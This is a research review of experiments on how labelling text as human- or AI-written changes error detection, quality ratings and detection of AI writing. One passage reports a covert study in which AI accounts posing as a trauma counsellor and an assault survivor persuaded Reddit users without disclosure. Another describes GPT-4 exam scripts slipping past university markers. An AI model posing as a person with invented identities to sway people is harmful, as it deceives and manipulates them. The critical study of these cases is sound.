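The order of the words mattered, apparently because participants read less carefully when they thought a person had done the reasoning. They explained that they took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had checked or corrected. An organisation that describes AI-drafted text as human work with AI help could make its reviewers less careful too.

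Readers rated faulty comments 0.82 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, but they rated sound comments about the same (3.81 with the AI label and 3.77 with the human label). If the AI label had only made readers stricter, it would have lowered their ratings of sound comments by a similar amount.

Politeness could still explain this pattern. Readers who noticed a fallacy might have been reluctant to give another person a very low mark, which would raise the ratings of faulty comments but not those of sound ones. The time readers spent on the evaluation counts against this explanation. Those who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" took an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else (p < .01). The difference is at most about six seconds per comment, but someone who notices a fallacy and politely ignores it has no obvious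 reason to finish sooner. The shorter times do not prove that haste caused the mistakes, because a reader who sees nothing wrong with an argument also has less to think about.

Readers who saw the human label were as confident in their ratings of faulty comments as of sound ones (3.79 and 3.78 out of 5), and about as confident as the other groups. Asking them how certain they were would not have revealed that the label had made their judgement worse.

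The researchers also gave the comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the label did not significantly alter any model's ratings for logic, but all three distinguished sound from faulty comments less well than people who saw no label. Gemini had the widest gap between its ratings of the two, at 1.17 to 1.34 points depending on the label, compared with 1.47 for those people.

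### Warnings about invented facts

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes tells them more than naming the AI does. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning on *hallucinations*, which are false or invented statements from a language model. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 general questions: a genuine one, one with a subtle falsehood and one with a blatant falsehood. In one set, the subtle version changed white to a "pale violet hue", and the blatant version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies.

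The 419 American participants each saw 18 answers, six of each kind. For 212 of them, every answer carried a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information. The other 207 saw the same answers without the notice. Everyone rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Answer | Without warning | With warning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
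| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | .671 |
| Subtle falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 | .026 |
| Blatant falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 | .002 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers but not in genuine ones. The gap in belief between genuine and blatantly false answers grew by about 20%, and the gap between genuine and subtly false answers by about 26%. The estimates are precise enough that a drop of more than about 0.1 points for genuine answers is unlikely. This looks like better discrimination, whereas in lie detection, warnings typically reduce belief in true statements about as much as in false ones.

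The difference may come from what people could check. Most people know enough to doubt that something white is neon green. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning worked because their participants, who were fairly well educated and used to technology, could tell truth from falsehood once they had a reason to try. The same warning on answers about an area of law that people don't know might only make them more suspicious.

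Even with the warning, people caught only 32% of the subtle falsehoods, up from 25% without it, and 57% of the blatant ones, up from 48%. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching a falsehood, so picking ratings at random would catch 40%. People did worse than that on subtle falsehoods because they tended to believe any plausible answer.

Participants could like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy. Warned participants disliked 31% of all answers, compared with 27% among unwarned participants, and the increase occurred only for false answers. This matters to developers who collect such reactions as reports of failure. However, the warning did not significantly reduce how often people liked or shared false answers.

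The experiment does not show what happens when people learn that the writer is an AI, because both groups may have known already. According to the paper's ethics statement, participants knew the texts were machine-generated and could contain hallucinations. If the researchers told them this at the start, the control group knew too, and the experiment measured the effect of a reminder beside every answer. The answers also appeared in ChatGPT's colours, which some people would have recognised even with the logos blurred.

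The errors were also artificial, since the researchers had to coax GPT-3.5 into making things up. Of every 18 answers, 12 were false. A general warning is more accurate and useful for such a set than for the output of a system that is nearly always right. People who constantly see the warning on sound answers may learn to ignore it.

### Editing scientific abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* is unusual because it compares true labels with no labels for both human and AI text. The researchers took the abstracts (short summaries) of 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each paper from extracts of it. They asked 297 people with a background in computing to edit three abstracts each, and told only some of them whether a person or an AI had written the abstracts.

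Editors could win a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. Three reviewers, who did not know who had written the first draft, compared each edited abstract with the published one on a scale where 50 meant equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and an abstract needed two votes to be accepted.

The researchers measured editing by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

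| First draft | Editors told the source? | Average edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who knew that a person had written the abstract changed about 20% less (p = .045), which fits the idea that people are reluctant to interfere with human work. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated every abstract as independent even though each person edited three, and someone who edits one abstract heavily will probably edit the others heavily too.

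Editors did not edit the abstract more when they knew an AI had written it, so there is no sign of overcorrection here. The average amount of editing fell from 245 to 211, although this could easily be chance (p = .176). The paper concludes that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when editors knew the source, but its averages are in the opposite direction.

Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts revised by informed editors, against 70.6% of those revised by the other editors (p = .081). If this difference is real, it is the most encouraging result in the experiment, because people who knew the source improved the text more while changing less of it. The researchers suggest that the amount of editing partly explains the improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the averages, since reviewers tended to accept abstracts with more edits and the informed editors made fewer. The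 informed editors may have chosen better edits, or the difference may be due to chance.

An analysis of style was inconclusive. The researchers computed 36 measures, such as the share of passive sentences and the number of words before the main clause, and found no reliable effect of telling editors the source. Among editors who knew the source, those with AI abstracts made sentences more direct, while those with human abstracts tended to lengthen sentence openings. But these two groups edited different texts as well as seeing different labels, so we can't tell what effect the label had.

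The effect of the AI label also depended on people's attitudes. Editors who said they would use AI for this kind of writing edited an abstract much less when they knew an AI had written it, but the label made little difference to editors who would not use AI. The label's effect on professional programmers reviewing code similarly varied with their trust in AI.

The experiment provides little evidence about finding errors. The researchers planted none, and had checked the extracts they gave GPT-4o. Reviewers also saw only edited abstracts, so the experiment doesn't show how many unedited AI drafts they would have accepted. An edit distance of 200 could represent a corrected claim and a clearer explanation, or a series of pointless substitutions.

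### Revising translations

Translators call correcting a machine translation *post-editing* and correcting a human translation *revision*. Daems and Macken (2020) used these terms to mislead some professional translators about the source of a text, giving some a machine translation to "revise" and others a human translation to "post-edit". According to *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* (Li and Daems, 2025), the translators made the most changes, and the greatest improvements, when they worked on a machine translation but believed that a person had written it.

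This is the opposite of the result for online comments, where people missed more when they believed the author was human. This may be because the label also changed the task. Post-editors are often told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, while revisers may feel free to improve style. Professionals may also have learned to tolerate some roughness in machine translation that they would not accept from a colleague. In either case, truthfully telling translators that a machine produced the text could lower their standards.

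Li and Daems looked for a similar effect among 16 Chinese students training as translators. Each student received English translations of a short news text and a short literary text, one done by a person and the other by the program DeepL. The researchers matched the translations so that each contained eight errors. The students did not know whether a person or DeepL had done each translation, so they guessed, explained their guesses and then corrected the translations.

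Each revision's score was the number of errors the student corrected minus the number they introduced, divided by the number in the original, with serious errors counted twice. A perfect revision scores 1. A score of 0 means the student did as much harm as good, or made no difference. This measure is better than a simple count of corrections because it penalises overcorrection that damages the text.

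| Translation | Student believed a machine wrote it | Student believed a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, news | 0.20 (7 students) | 0.29 (1 student) |
| Human, news | 0.04 (4 students) | 0.20 (4 students) |
| Machine, literary | 0.30 (6 students) | 0.29 (2 students) |
| Human, literary | – | 0.01 (8 students) |

Li and Daems conclude that students revised better when they believed that the news text was human and the literary text was machine-made. They suggest that people are more sceptical of a source they consider unsuited to the genre. The groups are far too small to support this conclusion. The result for machine-translated news depends on a single student, and the result for literary text depends on a difference of 0.01. Even the larger difference for human-translated news could mean that better translators were more likely to guess correctly, since the researchers did not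 assign the beliefs at random.

The students' reasons are more informative than their scores. Half of the students given the machine-translated news text took a mistake in the name of China's Belt and Road Initiative as evidence that a machine had translated it. Another student thought the mistake pointed to a human translator, because machines usually get terminology right. A reviewer who believed this and was told that the text came from a machine might not check the terms, and so miss the error.

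The text itself had a much clearer effect than beliefs about it. Students scored 0.30 on average for the machine's literary translation and 0.01 for the human one (p = .001). Both versions had the same number of errors, but the machine's had twice as many errors of meaning, which are easier to notice than awkward phrasing. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) similarly suggests that editors may miss errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, while unfamiliar machine patterns make errors stand out. Comparing truthfully labelled human text with truthfully labelled AI text would therefore mix the effect of the label with the effect of the writing.

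In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) mixed sentences translated by humans and by machines, and told professional translators that a machine had produced them all. They worried that translators who knew about the mixture would judge the machine's sentences more harshly, partly because many translators fear that machines will replace them. The translators found wrong terms, omissions and typographical problems in about as many human sentences as machine ones. The machine sentences took more effort to correct in only two of the three language pairs.

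The study had no comparison group that knew the true sources, so it cannot show how much the label mattered. The translators may have found real errors in the human sentences that they would otherwise have missed, or they may have faulted sound human sentences because they thought a machine had written them. But the result shows that a reviewer who concentrates on the machine's sentences could miss many problems in the human ones.

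Believing that someone has already checked a text may reassure reviewers as much as believing that a person wrote it. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a study in which reviewers received both raw machine translations and ones that human editors had already corrected. The researchers expected reviewers to make more changes to the raw translations but did not find this. One of the researchers, Tamchyna, suspected that the reviewers had assumed all the translations were already correct. The study did not test this guess, since it did not vary what reviewers believed, but it would be easy to test by telling half of them that nobody had checked the text.

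### What unlabelled readers already suspect

An AI label can only add suspicion if people were not suspicious already. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, most programmers who saw no label had not suspected an AI, so the label could still help them. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw no label seem to have been suspicious already. They trusted the commenter as little as readers who saw the AI label did, and were at least as good at recognising fallacies. If many of them already suspected an AI, they would have learned little from the label.

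That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not report how many of the readers who saw no label suspected an AI. Readers may instead have distrusted comments that came with no source. When participants ranked the five kinds of source at the end, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last, and some called undisclosed sources suspicious. But people who have never seen the other labels may not notice that theirs is missing. Or the introduction to fallacies may have put everyone on their guard, and the human label may then have reassured those who saw it.

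Labels do not completely replace people's own suspicions. Some participants who saw the human label thought an AI had been involved because the comments were so polished, and some who saw the AI label took typing errors as a sign of a person. Both reactions would make the labelled groups more alike and reduce the label's measured effect.

The abstract-editing experiment has a similar gap. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* did not measure whether people who edited AI abstracts without knowing the source suspected that AI had written them. Nearly nine in ten of these people said they could often recognise AI writing, which is different from suspecting the particular abstract they were editing. Those who said this made larger edits than the rest, with an average edit distance of 257 against 158, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for confidence,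 perceived readability, gender and education.

Researchers could close this gap by asking unlabelled participants who they thought had written the text. This question should come last, because asking it first, as Li and Daems did, alerts people to the possibility of a machine author. If prior suspicion explains the mixed results, unlabelled people who assumed a human author should miss more errors than people given an AI label, and those who suspected an AI should do about as well as the labelled group. Suspicious readers may also be more careful in general, which would confound the comparison. But it would still help predict how labels will work as AI text becomes more common. As more people assume that any text may come from a machine, AI labels will give them less new information, and claims of human authorship could have a greater effect in making them less careful.

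## Rating the quality of work labelled as AI-made

Evaluators can check a bug or a false claim against the facts, but not whether a story is enjoyable or a letter sincere. Experiments on ratings can therefore rarely show whether a label makes people more accurate, but they provide the most direct evidence of bias in scoring.

### True labels and swapped labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues collected 16,200 choices from online workers who compared a text by a person with one by a language model. Depending on the task, workers chose the more readable of two encyclopedia introductions, the news summary that gave the most relevant information clearly, or the more persuasive of two arguments. Some saw the texts marked only "1" and "2", some saw labels that correctly identified the human and AI texts, and others saw those labels swapped.

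Workers who saw no labels could hardly tell the human text from the AI text. They misidentified the human text half of the time for introductions and arguments, and 43% of the time for summaries. The table shows how often people preferred the text that a human had actually written, and the equivalent figures from Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Average of true and swapped |
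|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 48% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 42% |
| Arguments | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 48% |
| Literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 45% |

True labels raised the human text's share by about 15 or 16 percentage points in each of Zhu and colleagues' tasks. Their headline figure of "over 30%" is a relative increase, since 64.8% is about a third more than 48.8%.

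Most workers preferred whichever text had the human label, even when the labels were swapped. This suggests that the true labels had not helped them notice real strengths in the human texts, since those strengths were still there after the swap. Averaging the two labelled conditions, in which each text carries each label once, gives almost the same result as having no labels. The labels therefore seem to have given a fairly constant bonus to texts labelled human, without changing how much the writing itself mattered. This resembles a shift in the criterion with no change in sensitivity, although averages cannot show whether workers became better or worse at choosing within particular pairs.

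Asking people to choose between two similar texts also makes a small bias look large. If a worker thinks two summaries are equally good, even a slight preference for human authors can decide which one they pick. A 16-point shift therefore doesn't mean people thought the AI's text was much worse.

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels had about half as large an effect. Labels also cut the time per verdict from 116 seconds to about 90, so some readers may have used them as a shortcut.

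One of the 30 styles in that experiment had a rule that readers could check: tell the story without the letter "e". The human version obeyed the rule, and GPT-4's broke it nine times. GPT-4's version was chosen by 12 of 31 readers (39%) when the labels were true and by 6 of 33 (18%) when it was labelled as human, so the false label did not make the faulty text more popular. With so few readers the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that labels have less influence when people can check the work against a rule.

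AI judges can share people's bias against text labelled as AI-made. Thirteen language models given the same task chose GPT-4's text 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, a gap two and a half times as large as the one for people. In a follow-up with 14 models, the judges often gave different reasons when the labels changed. For example, a dialect praised as authentic under a "human" label was called exaggerated under an "AI" label.

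### The penalty for creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, provides the most extensive evidence on single works. It reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a poem or short story, usually by ChatGPT, and were told that either an AI or a person had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. For a story that would otherwise get 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 points.

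The penalty is small, but the researchers could not find a reliable way to reduce it. They tried:

- writing about animals, aliens or robots instead of people
- having participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities
- giving participants more information about the AI, or giving it a name and a personality
- describing the AI as a tool that people use

Some factors seemed to affect the penalty for work labelled as AI-made in one experiment but not in the next. For instance, giving the AI a personality made the penalty larger in an experiment with 864 people, but two follow-up experiments did not reproduce this.

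Crediting a story to a person who had used AI lowered its appeal about as much as crediting it to AI alone. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prizewinning stories by human writers. A story's appeal fell by 0.393 points when readers were told that an AI had written it, and by 0.390 when they were told that a person had written it with AI. Visual art may be different, since *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued collaborations with AI less than human work but more than purely AI-made work.

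In an earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three researchers, Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on ratings of creative or descriptive writing. The later series deserves more weight because the penalty kept appearing over 15 months and with many different texts, whereas a single early experiment can easily miss an effect of about 6%.

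All 16 experiments compared an AI label with a human one. Adding a group without a label could change the interpretation, as in Nahar and colleagues' work on logical fallacies.

### Small effects and bonuses for human work

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by the language model Claude, with a label attributing it to a human writer, a label attributing it to Claude, or no label. The average ratings, out of 7, were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The differences were not statistically significant.

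This study is only weak evidence against a penalty. Work labelled as human-made scored 0.20 points higher than work labelled as AI-made, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, which easily includes the 0.3 points suggested by Raj and colleagues' average. The study is more useful as a warning that the penalty may disappear when AI-labelled work is compared with unlabelled work.

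Readers clearly noticed the label, because they estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when told a human wrote it, but 6 minutes when told Claude did. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, yet this difference in estimated time barely changed the average ratings. Opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average, since people with a positive view of AI were much more willing to recommend the AI-labelled story than people with a negative view.

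Other work suggests that labels can raise scores for human work without lowering them for AI work. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) describes a study by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated content more favourably when they knew that human experts had produced it, but knowing that AI was involved made little difference. If an organisation compared a chatbot's work with its employees' under true labels, the labels would therefore still widen the gap in the employees' favour, even without lowering the chatbot's scores.

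If an AI's work is clearly better, people may still prefer it when it is labelled as AI-made. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. They varied both the real author and the label. The table gives average ratings of overall quality, out of 5, from the 641 people in their first experiment.

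| Real author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher under every label, whereas labelling advice as AI-made lowered its ratings by 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with no label. The label's effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = .038, where they required .01), and a second experiment with 500 people also gave only limited evidence of a bias against AI.

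Two choices by the researchers limit how far this result applies. They used the AI advice that earlier readers had found most human, which may have made the AI label less important or less believable. They also excluded 288 of the 931 participants for misremembering their instructions. This left 268 people in the group with the AI label but only 155 in the group with no label, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

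The difference in format may partly explain why Festor and colleagues found a much smaller label effect than Zhu and colleagues. Festor and colleagues' participants saw every piece of advice under the same label, so they never had to choose between "human" and "AI". Zhu and colleagues' workers saw the two labels side by side, which encourages people to base their choice on the labels.

However, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* also used side-by-side comparisons and found only a small effect. In a self-described field experiment, 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. Most preferred the AI's answers, and telling them the source of each answer reduced this preference but did not reverse it. The reported coefficient of 0.109 means that disclosure raised the human answers' share of choices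 by at most about three percentage points.

Even that small shift is uncertain, because the researchers calculated their margin of error by grouping participants by gender, which is unreliable with so few groups. A standard calculation for 3,206 choices gives a larger margin, and with that margin the effect would not be statistically significant. The AI's answers were also longer on average than the human ones, which may have made them more popular with or without labels.

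The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) combined dozens of studies and found that people responded less favorably on average when they knew AI had been used. But the results differed so much between studies that they cast doubt on whether this bias is a general feature of how people respond to art. The size of the bias varied with the evaluator's age and the style of the picture.

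### When the author can legitimately matter

A lower rating for AI work isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone may value a poem about grief partly because the poet lost a friend, so they have a reason to value it less if they learn that an AI wrote it. Literary theorists have long disagreed about whether who wrote a work should matter in this way. If it should, a reader who doesn't know that an AI wrote the poem lacks relevant information, and the informed reader's lower rating is the better one.

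Some of the evidence fits this defence. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, whenever the researchers measured how authentic people found a story, that measure statistically accounted for the penalty. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the supposed author of a text, then told them what share of it had come from an AI and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, care and likability generally fell, and fell most for social and personal writing. That seems reasonable for something like a thank-you letter, which is meant to show that the sender took some trouble.

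This defence doesn't fully explain the penalty for an AI label, though. Raj and colleagues told some of 3,590 readers to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty did not differ significantly between the two groups. A story's coherence doesn't depend on who wrote it, so readers who lowered that rating because of the label were letting their feelings about the author affect their judgement of the text.

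The meta-analysis of visual art found a similar pattern. The bias was strongest in judgements of knowledge and meaning, where the artist plausibly matters. People's sensory responses to the pictures also showed a small bias, even though a label doesn't change how a picture looks.

Who wrote a claim can be evidence of its accuracy, even though it doesn't change whether the claim is true. A reader who can't check a date, for example, may sensibly trust it more if it comes from a reliable source. This could justify some of the effect reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, but it does not justify all such effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a study in which readers rated news articles more favourably when told that a person had written them, even when the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility in a blind test.

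Evaluators who score accuracy have a particular reason not to treat reputation as evidence, because doing so can lead people to count the same information twice. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model still invents facts as often as the old one. If testers mark doubtful answers as false because the old model was unreliable, the new model's score will partly reflect the old model's reputation, and the company could mistake it for new evidence. It would do better to have testers use the reputation only to decide how carefully to check answers, and base the score on what they find.

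Ratings of relevance should depend even less on who wrote the text. Zhu and colleagues' workers had the full news article, so they could check whether a summary included the main points. Yet the label changed their choices about as much for summaries as for persuasive arguments. Some may have trusted the human summary because they had not read the article closely, but failing to check doesn't justify counting the author in the score.

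The harm from penalising work labelled as AI-made depends on how the scores are used. A constant penalty, like equal leniency, leaves the ranking of two AI models unchanged. But it can change the decision if testers compare a model with human professionals or require it to reach a fixed score before release.

### What blind raters believe

People still form their own beliefs about the source without a label. In the online picture test, Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. This link appeared for all 50 pictures and remained after accounting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human".

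Even among the respondents most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those people believed that a human had made it.

The participants named their favourites after making all their guesses, so they may have picked from the pictures they already thought were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem's quality before guessing its author. Each extra point on the seven-point scale went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing "human". The ratings were a poor clue to authorship, because readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

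Readers who were given no authorship labels rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be an AI's, after adjusting for differences between the poems. In other groups, telling readers that the poems were by a named poet rather than an AI raised ratings by 0.81 points. Readers' own guesses were therefore associated with about as large a difference as explicit labels, which matters for blind evaluation.

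It remains unclear whether people's ratings influence their guesses about authorship or the guesses influence the ratings. If people like a poem first and then infer that a person wrote it, the guess doesn't bias the rating. If they suspect an AI first and then like the poem less, the blind rating already contains the bias that hiding the label was meant to remove. People may also just want their rating and guess to agree. Recording the rating first doesn't settle this, because a reader can suspect an AI from the opening line. Chen and colleagues propose experiments that change people's enjoyment without changing the work, to see whether their guesses change too.

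This problem is worse in Zhu and colleagues' blind test, because workers had to guess which text a human wrote before they chose the better one. Their guesses and preferences were related, so the "no labels" column in the table may not show how people judge when they aren't thinking about the source.

The result can look unbiased even when most raters are biased. Suppose that two texts are equally good and that 65% of raters prefer whichever one they believe is human. If half of the raters guess correctly, the biases cancel out and each text wins half of the time. If 80% guess correctly, the human text wins 59% of the time, even though nobody has seen a label. Blinding protects a comparison between human and AI work only if raters can't tell which is which.

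## Spotting AI text, with and without being asked to look

How well people can tell AI text from human text may depend on whether anyone has asked them to try. Exam markers and forum users read for other reasons and may never wonder whether an AI wrote the text, whereas participants in detection experiments know from the start that one might have.

### Exam markers and forum users

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly added 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to the marking of five psychology modules at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Students took these exams at home, and the AI scripts made up about 5% of the total. The researchers did not edit the AI's answers or discard any bad ones.

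The markers, who knew nothing about the study, flagged only four of the 63 AI scripts for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. The AI scripts scored about five percentage points higher than the students' on average, or half a degree class. Only 16% of students beat the median AI mark for their module. The AI scripts scored lower than the students' in the one final-year module, but there were only three of them.

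These markers knew about AI. It was in the news every day, and their department had discussed the threat to exams and advised them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or relied on material outside the course. Some had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones. They were alert to cheating in general, but their main task was marking.

Markers also need more than a suspicion to flag work, because a flag starts a formal process against a student. The 6% hit rate could therefore mean that markers could not recognise GPT-4's writing, or that they wanted very strong evidence before reporting it. A false-alarm rate would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers could not calculate one because they did not know which real students had also used AI. The high marks suggest that most markers had no private doubts, since doubts would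 probably have made them less generous.

AI comments have also gone unchallenged in online discussions. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. Their invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

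*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on how the models were set up, compared with 3% of ordinary replies. It also states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The forum's members learned about the experiment from their moderators, who called it unauthorised. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university defended its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher.

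The comments provoked no public accusations, but some readers may have been suspicious and moved on without saying so, and the forum's extensive rules on civility may discourage accusations. Readers might also have spotted the AI text if someone had asked them to look. The researchers had made detection harder than it would be for a typical chatbot reply by generating 16 replies to each post, having a language model choose the best, and checking it themselves before posting.

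People sometimes suspect AI authorship without being asked about it. Among 863 critical Amazon reviews in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 4.4% suggested that an AI had written the book under review. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, a small sample (13 of 37 reviews), and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Books about AI may prompt readers to suspect AI, or they may contain more AI text. The reviews don't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which books an AI wrote.

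Suspicion can also affect a decision without anyone voicing it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's programme that banned AI but did not systematically check for it. Among similar applicants with essays of similar quality, each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6 percentage point lower chance of admission. The applicants may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, but if the penalty is real, a count of accusations would have missed it.

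Isley and colleagues also asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each on how likely they were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, so the officers had a limited ability to recognise AI writing. The true figure may differ a little, because the researchers used detection software to determine which essays were AI-written.

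### Readers who know that AI may be involved

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* reports a study by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women held typed conversations with a human or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. This is the most direct evidence that alertness helps, but with so few people the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Unlike people reading a finished text, the women could also ask their own questions, as interrogators can in a Turing test.

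Readers of finished texts are usually bad at spotting AI writing, even when they know what they are looking for. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news pieces on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Machine-written and human-written pieces got almost the same average rating, and none of the six language models was noticeably easier to recognise than the others.

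That result is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Participants did not know that about 98% of the pieces were machine-written. If the ratings followed the same proportions, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human text. With so few ratings of human text, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Simple accuracy is also meaningless here, because someone who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time.

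Loth and colleagues also found that some participants distrusted nearly everything and others trusted nearly everything, whatever the source, so they differed in criterion. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 pieces, but after about 30 it fell and participants increasingly called the news fake. Evaluators may therefore become more suspicious as they tire, without becoming more observant.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, explain why looking for AI may not help. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, they correctly identified whether a profile was written by a person or an AI only 50–52% of the time. Offering them money for correct answers did not help, nor did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

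Participants still agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they shared ideas about what AI writing looks like. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that influenced participants' verdicts with those that actually distinguished AI-written profiles from human-written ones.

| Feature | What readers thought it suggested | What it really suggested |
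|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive text | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| "I" and "my", or mentions of family | Human | Neither |

A separate group of people judged only whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then attributed a profile to AI if at least one in three of its raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly whether a profile was written by AI. Part of this advantage may come from combining several people's answers. But the result resembles the one with PARRY, where psychiatrists who could not tell which patient was the program still gave its replies clearly worse ratings.

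Shared misconceptions are also easy to exploit. When the researchers selected AI profiles with features people associate with humans, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of real people's profiles.

### Experience and feedback

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing (d′ = 0.1). The five who often used language models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3% of the human ones (d′ = 3.3).

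All nine knew their task was to find AI text, so that knowledge can't explain the difference between them. The frequent users knew which words ChatGPT overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised its formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. They also thought correct grammar was a sign of a human writer, though people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. Despite their poor results, they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

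The researchers noticed that one of their first five readers was exceptionally good, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not assign this experience at random, and people who edit for a living may simply be more careful readers.

Merely encountering AI text doesn't seem to teach people to spot it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes research in which greater exposure to a mixture of human and AI content online did not improve detection and may have made AI text seem more human. This may be because people scrolling through social media rarely find out whether a suspicious post came from an AI, whereas people who edit ChatGPT's drafts always know the source and can learn the patterns in its writing.

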